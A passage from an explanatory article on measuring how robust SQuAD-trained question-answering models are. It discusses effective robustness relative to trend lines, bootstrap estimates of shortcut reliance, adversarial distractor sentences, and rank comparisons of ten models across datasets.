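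No model gets half the questions right on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA or NewsQA. ELECTRA-L and DeBERTa3-L tie on SQuAD and are almost level on TriviaQA, but ELECTRA-L scores 17 points higher on SearchQA. A higher raw score doesn't show that ELECTRA-L is more robust.

### What a raw score mixes together

A model's score on a new dataset depends partly on its general ability to find answers, which helps on every dataset whether or not the model also uses shortcuts. It also depends on how closely the model's answers match the new annotators' conventions, such as how long an answer should be. The score combines both factors with any robustness the model has.

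How well a model fits a dataset's answer style can greatly affect its score. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested leaderboard models on the four SquadShifts sets. XLNet, the best of them on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 points of F1 on *New York Times* articles but 40 points of exact match. It was evidently still finding roughly the right words but returning a slightly different span. The gap remained after they normalised the Unicode characters, and they did not find the cause. Exact match would rank XLNet far down on that dataset, probably for reasons that have little to do with reading.

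Some of the drop in score on a new dataset may not be due to the model. Miller and colleagues point out that human F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA.

General ability is the biggest problem for rankings. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the new test set, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, and they treat accuracy on the original test as a confounder.

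### Strong SQuAD models usually lead elsewhere

Across more than 100 models, Miller and colleagues found that F1 on SQuAD predicted F1 on the SquadShifts sets. A straight line accounted for 99% of the variation between models (R²) on new Wikipedia articles, 97% on the *New York Times*, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon reviews. Each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon. The average model scored 17.4 points lower on Amazon than on SQuAD, while the researchers, who answered about 1,000 questions per dataset, scored 3.0 points lower. The models therefore had weaknesses on the new text, but they shared them, and their ranking hardly changed.

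SquadShifts copies SQuAD's way of collecting questions, which might explain the regularity. Awadalla and colleagues tested a much wider range in 2022. They took SQuAD 1.1 as the reference and scored over 350 models on 15 other datasets, including SquadShifts and most of the MRQA collection. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Plotting average F1 on the 15 datasets against F1 on SQuAD, they found that the fully fine-tuned models lay close to a single straight line, once they had rescaled both axes with the logit,

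logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, and going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75. A percentage can't go above 100, so a relationship between two percentages often bends near the top, and the logit straightens it.

The pattern also appears outside question answering. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and found similar lines for many pairs of datasets. Changing the training time, the settings or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. In one of the exceptions, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution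 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line can be an artefact of pooling dissimilar examples.

*Accuracy on the Line* also offers a small mathematical model of why a line might appear. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers scattered around yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the new dataset multiply the signal μ by α and the noise σ by γ, and also push the signal a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

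Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. (Φ⁻¹ rescales percentages much as the logit does.) The last term moves a classifier off the line, and it shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it.

The result therefore holds only if the shift is unrelated to the differences between the models. If a shortcut that some models rely on more than others fails on a new dataset, the last term should differ between models and the points should scatter. They would stay near a line only if reliance on the shortcut rose or fell with in-domain accuracy.

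### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed measuring robustness as the distance from the line. They fit the trend to ordinary models and write β(x) for the OOD accuracy it predicts from in-domain accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

An ordinary model has ρ near zero. In statistical terms, ρ is the residual from the fitted trend.

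Suppose that many ordinary SQuAD models follow the trend logit(OOD) = 0.8 × logit(SQuAD) − 1.2, and an evaluator wants to compare two new models. Model A scores 80% on SQuAD. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, so the trend predicts an OOD logit of −0.091, which is an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^0.091) = 47.7%. Model B scores 90% on SQuAD, and its predicted OOD accuracy is 63.6%.

| Invented model | SQuAD | New dataset | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
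|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 52% | 47.7% | +4.3 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 63.6% | −3.6 |

B scores 8 points higher on the new dataset but about 8 points lower on effective robustness. B is still the better choice for someone whose questions look like the new dataset, because it answers more of them correctly. But its lead isn't evidence that it relies less on shortcuts, since an ordinary model with B's SQuAD score would have scored even higher on the new dataset.

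Subtracting one score from the other would not allow for in-domain accuracy. On this trend, an ordinary model with 80% on SQuAD drops 32 points and one with 95% drops 19, so ranking models by the size of the drop would favour the stronger model even though neither departs from the trend.

Real trends can be about as steep as the invented one. For ImageNet, the standard image-classification dataset, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 for average accuracy on several shifted test sets, with a correlation of 0.99. An ordinary classifier that scores 80% on ImageNet should average about 39% on those sets.

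One weakness of ρ is that a training method can raise it by lowering in-domain accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also compare each treated model's OOD accuracy with that of the same model without the treatment. On one test built from video frames, image models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

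The trend may also not be a straight line. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near zero on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the trend with two line segments. AdversarialQA's collectors filtered its questions in a similar way, so a single straight line could mislead there too.

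### Which models rose above the trend

Apart from fine-tuning models to write answers, most of the differences that Awadalla and colleagues examined had little effect on robustness. Among models fine-tuned to mark spans, those with different architectures lay on the same line, and size made little difference to effective robustness. Training only a small part of the network didn't help, and neither did RXF or FreeLB, two training methods designed to make models more robust.

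Models not fine-tuned on SQuAD were the clearest exceptions. Some were zero-shot, receiving only the passage and the question. Others used in-context learning, with one or four solved examples in the input and no change to the parameters. Both groups lay well above the trend for fine-tuned models. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples grew.

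In-context models' effective robustness is less of an advantage than it sounds. The best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other datasets as the best in-context model, and more than 10 points better on SQuAD. A zero-shot model's effective robustness comes partly from not having trained on SQuAD, which raises a fine-tuned model's score there. The results also cover models of 2022, such as OPT and GPT-J, so we can infer little from them about current systems. They remain relevant to the ten models in the table, which are fine-tuned networks of the same generation or older.

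Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times with different random seeds and found negligible differences in average effective robustness. This is reassuring for comparisons based on one training run, although an average over 15 datasets could hide larger differences on individual datasets.

### The ten models against their own trend

The ten models are too few for a reliable baseline, but their published scores are enough to show which datasets follow SQuAD. With both scores on the logit scale, a straight line has these values of R²:

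| Dataset | R² with SQuAD score |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.84 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.82 |
| NewsQA | 0.68 |
| SearchQA | 0.13 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.12 |

Without BERT-B, the weakest model, the figure for NaturalQuestions falls to zero.

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are also the two datasets whose rankings matched shortcut reliance worst. The rankings from the other three matched it well, but their scores largely repeat the SQuAD scores. TriviaQA, for example, puts the models in nearly the same order as SQuAD, so an evaluator who already has the SQuAD scores learns fairly little from adding it. The agreement with shortcut reliance may still be genuine if models that are better on SQuAD also rely less on shortcuts, but then much of the information was already available from the in-domain test.

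A dataset on which scores depart from the trend line adds information, but it may be about something other than robustness. ELECTRA-L scores 10.5 points above the line on SearchQA and DeBERTa3-L 6.3 points below it, but both are within a tenth of a point of the line on TriviaQA. XLM-R-L is 13 points below the line on NaturalQuestions and slightly above it on TriviaQA. If these departures reflected how well a model reads in general, they should appear on more than one dataset.

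Awadalla and colleagues provide independent evidence that SearchQA is unusual, as they also found that gains on SQuAD brought smaller gains there than on other datasets. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mostly reflect how well a model handles the section markers and citation marks in their passages. An evaluator could test this by removing both and scoring the models again.

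NaturalQuestions is more puzzling, because Awadalla and colleagues did not find it exceptional. They used the MRQA version, whereas the Štefánik paper links to one without short reference answers, so the choice of version is an obvious possible explanation. The narrow range of the ten models, which score between 81% and 89% on SQuAD, may also explain the difference, because a trend that is clear from weak models to strong ones can disappear among models that are nearly equal.

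### When researchers retrain on each dataset

A separate study suggests that NaturalQuestions does not inherently favour different models from SQuAD. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared 20 modelling approaches (architectures with their training procedures) on 32 datasets. They trained each approach afresh on every dataset and tested it on that same dataset, so all the scores are in-domain.

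The approaches ranked similarly on SQuAD and the MRQA version of NaturalQuestions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84, and on SQuAD and NewsQA, with a tau of 0.87. Exact match scores on SQuAD ranged from 65% to 89%, and such a wide range makes similar rankings more likely. Still, an architecture that learns SQuAD well usually learns NaturalQuestions well, so when SQuAD-trained models rank differently on NaturalQuestions, the cause is more likely to be what transfers from SQuAD or how the evaluator scored the models.

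The agreement did not hold on bAbI, a set of simple artificial tasks. Most approaches scored either almost perfectly or near chance on it, which gave little basis for ranking them.

Liu and colleagues also built a dataset of random words, in which a model could find the answer only by loosely matching the words around it to the question. Older models without pretraining ranked much the same on this dataset as on SQuAD. Since the random words had no meaning to understand, models can rank similarly on two datasets even if neither measures comprehension. The similarity did not hold for pretrained models, the kind in the Štefánik study.

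### Whether the departures agree with each other

If effective robustness were a stable property of a model, a model above the trend on one dataset would tend to be above it on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025), Boglioni and colleagues tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on either SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on the other dataset and six more. They saved several copies of the model, called checkpoints, during each run and scored each one on all the datasets.

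Checkpoints that do well in-domain tend to do well elsewhere, so raw OOD scores would rise and fall together for an uninteresting reason. The researchers removed this effect by fitting a curve f_d for each OOD dataset d that predicts the score s_d at checkpoint t from the in-domain score, and keeping the residual:

e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s_ID(t)).

The partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation of their residuals,

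ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂).

The residual applies the idea of effective robustness to points during training instead of finished models. The partial correlation between two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and agreement did not increase with model size.

This is weaker evidence about SQuAD models than it may seem. The task is different, and the researchers fine-tuned on only 32 to 128 examples, whereas SQuAD has about 87,000. They also compared checkpoints of one model rather than different models, as an evaluator would. Some of the sign changes may also be noise. After training on 128 examples, the OPT models scored between 46% and 51% on the PAWS test set, where guessing gives 50%, and residuals from such scores carry little information.

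For the ten question-answering models, the same calculation gives results that vary with the pair of test datasets. After regressing out SQuAD accuracy on the logit scale, the partial correlation is 0.87 between TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.69 between TriviaQA and NewsQA, and 0.61 between AdversarialQA and NewsQA. Between SearchQA and NaturalQuestions it is −0.08, so how far a model is above or below the trend on one of these two datasets is almost unrelated to how far it is above or below the trend on the other.

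The three high figures depend heavily on T5-L, which beats its predicted score by 3.5 points on TriviaQA, 6.8 on AdversarialQA and 3.6 on NewsQA. Without T5-L, they fall to about 0.65, 0.3 and nearly zero. T5-L may be more robust than the other models. But if the researchers trained it to generate its answers, it belongs to the group that Awadalla and colleagues found to score above the trend, and its advantage may come as much from how it produces answers as from which features of the passage it relies on.

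## Measuring how far a model relies on shortcuts

Scores on other datasets don't establish whether T5-L is more robust than its rivals, so Štefánik and colleagues also measured reliance on shortcuts directly. They used Mikula and colleagues' procedure, which needs only the SQuAD validation set.

### From a suspected shortcut to a number

The procedure has five steps, shown here for the shortcut of relying on distance to the question's words:

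1. Write a heuristic, a function h that gives each example x a number. For this shortcut, h(x) is the number of words between the answer and the nearest word of the question.
2. Choose a threshold T. Examples with h(x) ≤ T form one segment and examples with h(x) > T form the other. For distance, T is 7.
3. Draw 100 bootstrap samples of 800 examples from each segment. In bootstrapping, the same example can appear more than once in a sample.
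4. Score the model on every sample by exact match. For each segment, find the lower limit L and the upper limit U that enclose the middle 95% of the scores.
5. Take the gap between the nearer ends of the two intervals, or zero if the intervals overlap.

As a formula, with the two segments numbered 1 and 2,

gap = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁).

Suppose a model gets 88% of the "near" questions right and 78% of the "far" ones. For accuracy p, a score on 800 questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/800), which is 1.15 points for the near segment and 1.46 for the far one. The middle 95% of scores lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

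| Segment | Accuracy | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (7 words or fewer) | 88% | 85.75% | 90.25% |
| Far (more than 7 words) | 78% | 75.13% | 80.87% |

The gap is 85.75 − 80.87 = 4.88 points. Mikula and colleagues call this number the model's prediction bias.

### Why the gap is a lower bound

The invented model does 10 points worse on the far questions, but its gap is less than half of that. If it scored 84% on them, the intervals would overlap and the gap would be zero. Mikula and colleagues accept this understatement so that a gap is unlikely to arise just from which questions happen to be in the set. They put the probability that the true difference is at least as large as the gap at 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%. Even this figure is cautious, because in the example the true difference would be smaller than the gap only if the errors in the two accuracies added up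 to more than 5.12 points, or 2.75 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1%.

The fixed sample size of 800 reduces the gap further. If the samples were as large as the segments (1,651 examples in the far segment and 8,919 in the near one), the same two accuracies would give a gap of about 7.3 points. However, a fixed sample size does give large and small segments intervals of similar width.

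The choice of threshold is another reason why the measured gap may be too small. Mikula and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave the largest gap, but normally required each segment to hold at least 1,600 examples, twice the sample size. The far segment barely meets this requirement, so a threshold of 8 would almost certainly have left it with too few examples. The gap might have kept growing at greater distances.

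The gap is therefore a lower bound on the difference in accuracy between the segments. It may still overstate how far the model relies on shortcuts, because the questions in one segment may be harder for any reader.

Štefánik and colleagues report a relative drop instead of a gap in points. They describe it as the minimum percentage of its accuracy that a model loses when the shortcut doesn't apply. They give no formula, but if they divide the gap by the accuracy on the easier segment, the invented model's drop is 4.88 / 88, or 5.5%. The same gap would be a larger drop for a weaker model, such as 7.0% for one that scored 70% on the easier segment.

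### The seven heuristics

Mikula and colleagues took five suspected shortcuts from earlier work and added two of their own, entity match and subject position. Štefánik and colleagues kept the five that they found significant for most of their models.

| Shortcut | Number given to each example | Threshold | Examples in the harder segment, of 10,570 | Kept in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to question words | Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 7 | 1,651 (16%) | Yes |
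| Answer length | Length of the answer | 4 | 3,124 (30%) | Yes |
| Keyword match | Similarity of the question and the answer, with more weight on rare words | 0.1 | 954 (9%) | Yes |
| Entity match | Named entities in the passage of the type that the question asks for | 0 | 5,006 (47%) | Yes |
| Shared words | Different words that occur in both the question and the passage | 3 | 3,281 (31%) | Yes |
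| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before the question's subject, after it, or after several mentions of it | 1 | 1,672 (16%) | No |
| Answer position | Which sentence of the passage contains the answer | Not listed | Not listed | No |

Small choices in how a heuristic is defined can move an example from one segment to the other. In the second Harrow Bridge passage, "Edith Marlowe drew the plans, and in 1911 Tobias Finch opened the Harrow Bridge," ten words separate the answer from "Harrow", which would put the example in the far segment. But the question, "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?", also contains "the", and only one word separates "Marlowe" from the "the" in "the plans". If function words count, the example belongs in the near segment, even though the shortcut gets this kind of question wrong. The paper's definition of the heuristic does not exclude function words.

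### Heuristics that do not match their descriptions

For the shared-words shortcut, Mikula and colleagues count the words that the question shares with the passage, whereas Štefánik and colleagues describe a model that relies on the answer itself containing words from the question. Both papers cite *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021), which measured overlap between the question Q and the passage C as a proportion of the question's length, |Q ∩ C| / |Q|.

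Counting the words a question shares with the passage can classify it differently from calculating the proportion shared. Shinoda and colleagues give the example "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", which shares 4 of its 14 words with the passage. They class a question as hard if the proportion is 0.3 or below, so this one, at 0.29, is hard. But 4 is above the count threshold of 3, so the count would put the question in the high-overlap segment. BERT wrongly answered "entertainment" instead of "business".

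The entity shortcut has a similar problem. Mikula and colleagues suspected that a passage with several names would confuse a model that answers a "who" question by looking for a name. Their heuristic counts the matching entities, but with a threshold of 0 it only separates passages that have none from passages that have at least one, so passages with one name and passages with five end up in the same segment. In their appendix, Štefánik and colleagues describe a model that expects the answer to contain the first entity of the right type. To test that, an evaluator would have to check whether the first matching entity is the answer.

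For keyword match, the heuristic differs from the shortcut that inspired it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the paper by Clark and colleagues that both teams cite, compares the question with each sentence of the passage, since a model might pick the most similar sentence and look for an answer there. Mikula and colleagues compare the question with the answer alone. They turn each into a list of word weights, q and a, in which rare words count for more, and compute the cosine similarity

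cos(q, a) = q · a / (‖q‖ ‖a‖).

This measure is zero whenever the question and answer have no words in common. For example, it is zero for "What causes precipitation to fall?" and "gravity", even though the sentence containing the answer may well be the one most similar to the question.

Most SQuAD answers are short and don't repeat the question, so the great majority of examples should fall below the 0.1 threshold. The harder segment has only 954 examples, which suggests that it contains the answers that do share keywords with the question. If so, the models did worse where keywords match, which is the opposite of what the shortcut's name implies. This would not show up in the score, because the formula counts a gap in either direction as reliance. A model may well have learned that answers rarely repeat the question, which would be a different shortcut.

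Štefánik and colleagues used the published code of Mikula and colleagues, so the measurements may well agree even where the two papers describe them differently. The code is therefore a better starting point for reproducing the measurements than the descriptions are.

### Reliance of SQuAD-trained models

Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained networks on SQuAD and measured each one's gap in exact-match points. To get a human reference, they used the validation set's duplicate answers to compare annotators with one another as if they were models, and reported the smallest gap.

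| Shortcut | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | ELECTRA-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-large | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer length | 12.5 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Keyword match | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Entity match | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Subject position | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
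| Answer position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Distance gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Every model's scores on near and far questions differ by at least 4.7 points, while human annotators did almost equally well on both. The gap is also clearly smaller for the two large networks than for the three base-sized ones.

A training experiment in *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) supports the same conclusion. BERT-base was trained only on the 33,256 SQuAD examples in which the nearest question word is to the left of the answer. On validation questions where that word is immediately to the right, it reached 71.6% F1, compared with 92.5% for the same network trained on all of SQuAD. Both models were tested on the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. The smaller training set can't be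 the main reason either, because F1 fell only from 90.3% to 88.4% on questions where the word is immediately to the left. The network had learned to look for answers to the right of question words. Training on all of SQuAD removes the preference for one side but not the effect of distance. F1 is above 90% when the nearest question word is one or two words from the answer, and about 82% when it is three or more words away.

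The largest gaps are for answer length, but they are weak evidence of a shortcut because humans have a gap of 13.6 points, larger than that of any of the five models. Mikula and colleagues suggest that the boundaries of long answers are harder to mark correctly. Exact match gives no credit for an answer whose boundaries are slightly wrong.

The human reference is approximate. The annotators were apparently compared with one another, whereas standard scoring gives a model credit for matching any of several reference answers. People disagree more about where long answers begin and end, so this difference in scoring may inflate the human gap. Reporting the smallest of the human gaps lowers the estimate.

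The idea that models expect short answers comes from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), which introduced AdversarialQA. Answers average 2.6 words in the paper's SQuAD data, 2.9 for questions that crowdworkers wrote to defeat BiDAF, and 3.2 for those written to defeat RoBERTa. But human exact match also fell, from 63.0% on the BiDAF questions to 58.1% on the RoBERTa ones, and the longest run of words shared by question and passage shrank from 3 words in SQuAD to 2. The questions with longer answers were also harder in other ways, so these figures don't show that answer length defeated the models.

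For shared words, three of the five models have gaps at or below the human figure of 0.4, and the other two are barely above it. Only distance, keyword match and entity match have gaps above the human level for every model. There is little sign that the models rely on the other two of the five shortcuts Štefánik and colleagues kept, beyond what natural difficulty would explain.

The zeros for answer position are surprising, because models learn this shortcut readily when the training data allow it. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on examples that could be solved in three ways: by looking in the first sentence, by finding the sentence that best matches the question's wording, or by taking the only entity of the right type. The models then did best on test questions that only the first-sentence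 rule could solve. But in ordinary SQuAD, this rule fails on about two thirds of the training examples, since only 28,263 of the 87,599 answers are in the first sentence (*Look at the First Sentence*, 2020). Shinoda and colleagues also found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer counterexamples a training set needs to even out a model's scores. A zero therefore shows that these models did not learn a measurable preference for answer position from SQuAD, though the same networks could still learn one from other data.

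### How well the measurements repeat

Mikula and colleagues trained each model once. Štefánik and colleagues later trained the same five networks with different settings, which gives a rough check on whether the measurements repeat. To make the 2024 figures comparable, the table divides each gap by the sum of the gap and the published score on the harder segment.

| Relative drop | Distance, 2024 (converted) | Distance, 2025 | Keyword match, 2024 (converted) | Keyword match, 2025 |
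|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| ELECTRA-base | 9.5% | 8.2% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 7.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.5% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| T5-large | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

For distance, the models rank in the same order both times, except that the two large networks nearly tie in 2024. For keyword match, ELECTRA-base goes from the second-smallest drop to the largest, and RoBERTa-large goes from the middle to the smallest by a wide margin. The models differ much less on keyword match than on distance, so a new training run can easily reorder them. A ranking by reliance on distance is therefore more trustworthy than one by reliance on keywords.

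The measured reliance on a shortcut also depends on which questions are used. Shinoda and colleagues' 2021 paper divides a development set and a test set from SQuAD by the overlap between question and passage. BERT-base scored 8.4 points lower on the low-overlap questions in the development set, but only 2.3 points lower in the test set. Judging by the published averages, low-overlap questions made up only about 5% and 7% of the two sets, so chance probably explains some of the difference. Bootstrapping one validation set gives a rough estimate of this uncertainty, but it treats questions about the same article as independent, which they may not be.

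### Comparing gaps across models and shortcuts

Mikula and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave BERT-base its largest gaps and then applied them to every model. This puts BERT-base at a disadvantage, because other models might have their largest gaps at different thresholds. On distance, BERT-base's gap is only 0.6 points larger than ELECTRA-base's, so the choice of threshold might account for the difference. That choice is unlikely to explain why BERT-base's gap is almost 4 points larger than those of the large models.

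A model can also reduce its gap by getting worse. If the invented model dropped from 88% to 82% on the near questions and stayed at 78% on the far ones, the two intervals would overlap and its gap would fall from 4.88 to zero. It would appear free of the shortcut, although it answered no more questions correctly. Mikula and colleagues therefore publish the accuracy on the harder segment next to each gap. BERT-base, for example, scores 70.7% on the far questions and RoBERTa-large 82.4%, so RoBERTa-large has both a smaller gap and higher accuracy on those questions. Štefánik and colleagues publish only the relative drops and the overall SQuAD scores, so it is harder to check whether the five downloaded models' smaller drops come with higher accuracy on the harder segment.

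Values for different shortcuts are not on a common scale. BERT-base has gaps of 2.6 for keyword match and 2.5 for entity match, but it may not rely equally on both, because one gap compares a small, unusual group of questions with all the rest, while the other splits the validation set almost in half. Mikula and colleagues warn against such comparisons when the values are close. Averaging over the shortcuts has the same problem. Answer length contributes 44% of BERT-base's total over the seven shortcuts, 56% of RoBERTa-large's, and 87% of the human total, so much of the average comes from the shortcut for which reliance is hardest to distinguish from natural difficulty.

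The segments also overlap. Questions whose words are far from the answer may more often have long answers, so the distance gap may include some of the effect of answer length. The small human gap for distance suggests that this effect is small, but it doesn't rule out that the distance gap mixes the effects of two shortcuts that affect only models.

In their study of shortcut preferences, Shinoda and colleagues deal with this by crossing the segments and testing models on questions that only one of the three rules solves, and on questions that none of them solve. Models scored higher where only the wording rule or only the entity rule worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. But crossing quickly shrinks the samples. If distance and length were unrelated, about 1,160 of the 1,651 far questions would have short answers, enough for samples of 800, but only about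 490 would have long ones.

### Building examples that defeat a shortcut

The alternative to sorting existing questions is to alter them so that a shortcut leads to a wrong answer. Jia and Liang did this with the sentences they added to SQuAD passages, such as the one about Jeff Dean. Their main method, called AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
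2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list covering 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.

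AddSent then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random, so every model gets the same sentence. AddOneSent cut the sixteen models' average F1 by almost 29 points, to 46.6%, while AddSent cut it by 39 points. The smaller drop is the fairer comparison for the human loss of 3.4 points.

This design controls for natural difficulty much better than a split does, because the question, answer and original passage stay the same and each example serves as its own comparison. The wrong answers can also be traced to the added sentence. In 96.6% of the cases where one of the four main models went from right to wrong, it chose a span inside that sentence. The figure for human readers was 27.3%, so Jia and Liang attributed most human errors to ordinary mistakes. They also inspected 100 failures of one model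 and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

The main risk of a constructed test is that it has regularities of its own. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with a false-answer sentence added at the end, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, and the retrained model reached only 39.2%, against 34.3% for the original. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. To prevent this, *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) places the added sentence at random positions and varies the false answers.

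The added sentences also never contain numbers or pronouns from the question. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* uses this fact to improve a training method meant to stop models from choosing sentences by their keywords. The method reached 51.8% F1 on AddSent with a keyword measure that ignored numbers and pronouns, compared with 48.3% with an ordinary keyword measure. Some of the improvement therefore came from knowing how the test was built.

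How strongly the added sentence distracts a model also depends on the length of the question. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which leaves a long question largely intact but can make a short one unrecognisable. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which one BiDAF system withstood the added sentence, but only 11.8% of those in which it failed. Some of a model's successes on AddSent therefore come from added sentences that were unlikely to distract it.

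Scores on adversarial SQuAD, like those on any test set, depend partly on general ability. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports the best AddSent result among the models it compares, but attributes it largely to high accuracy on normal questions, not to greater resistance to the attack. Subtracting the adversarial score from the normal score doesn't fully correct for this. Of Jia and Liang's sixteen models, the weakest lost the fewest points. It was a logistic regression baseline that fell from 50.4% to 23.2%, losing 54% of its score. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader lost more points, falling from 78.5% to 46.6%, but only 41% of its score, and it had the highest score of the sixteen on the altered passages. A relative drop, like the one Štefánik and colleagues use, ranks these two models more sensibly than a difference in points.

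Neither design alone measures how much accuracy a model would lose in ordinary use. Few real passages contain a sentence written to imitate the question, so users will seldom encounter the situation that produced the 29-point drop. The far segment consists of genuine SQuAD questions and makes up 16% of the validation set. That share could be much larger in a collection where questions and passages differ more in wording, and the same reliance on distance would then reduce a model's accuracy more.

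## Comparing the rankings of ten models

Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on each of six datasets and by their relative drop for each of five shortcuts, then compared the rankings. A test dataset does well in this comparison if the models that score highest on it also rely least on shortcuts.

To compare the ten models' overall shortcut reliance, the researchers ranked them on each of five shortcuts, from the smallest drop to the largest, and then ordered them by their average rank. ELECTRA-L came third, third, first, fourth and second, and its average of 2.6 was the lowest. T5-L and DeBERTa3-L tied for third with an average of 4.2.

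| Model | SQuAD | TriviaQA | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | NaturalQuestions | Shortcut reliance (1 = least) | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.61% |
| RoBERTa-L | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3.93% |
| T5-L | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4.65% |
| DeBERTa3-L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4.07% |
| XLM-R-L | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4.83% |
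| RoBERTa-B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.76% |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5.00% |
| RoBERTa-B (ours) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5.09% |
| ELECTRA-B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 5.19% |
| BERT-B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7.15% |

The models rank in much the same order on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA as in the reliance column. The SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rankings don't resemble that order or each other. For example, XLM-R-L is second on SearchQA and last on NaturalQuestions.

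### Counting pairs with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau turns the resemblance between two rankings into a number by looking at every pair of models. Ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead, and disagrees if they put different models ahead. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

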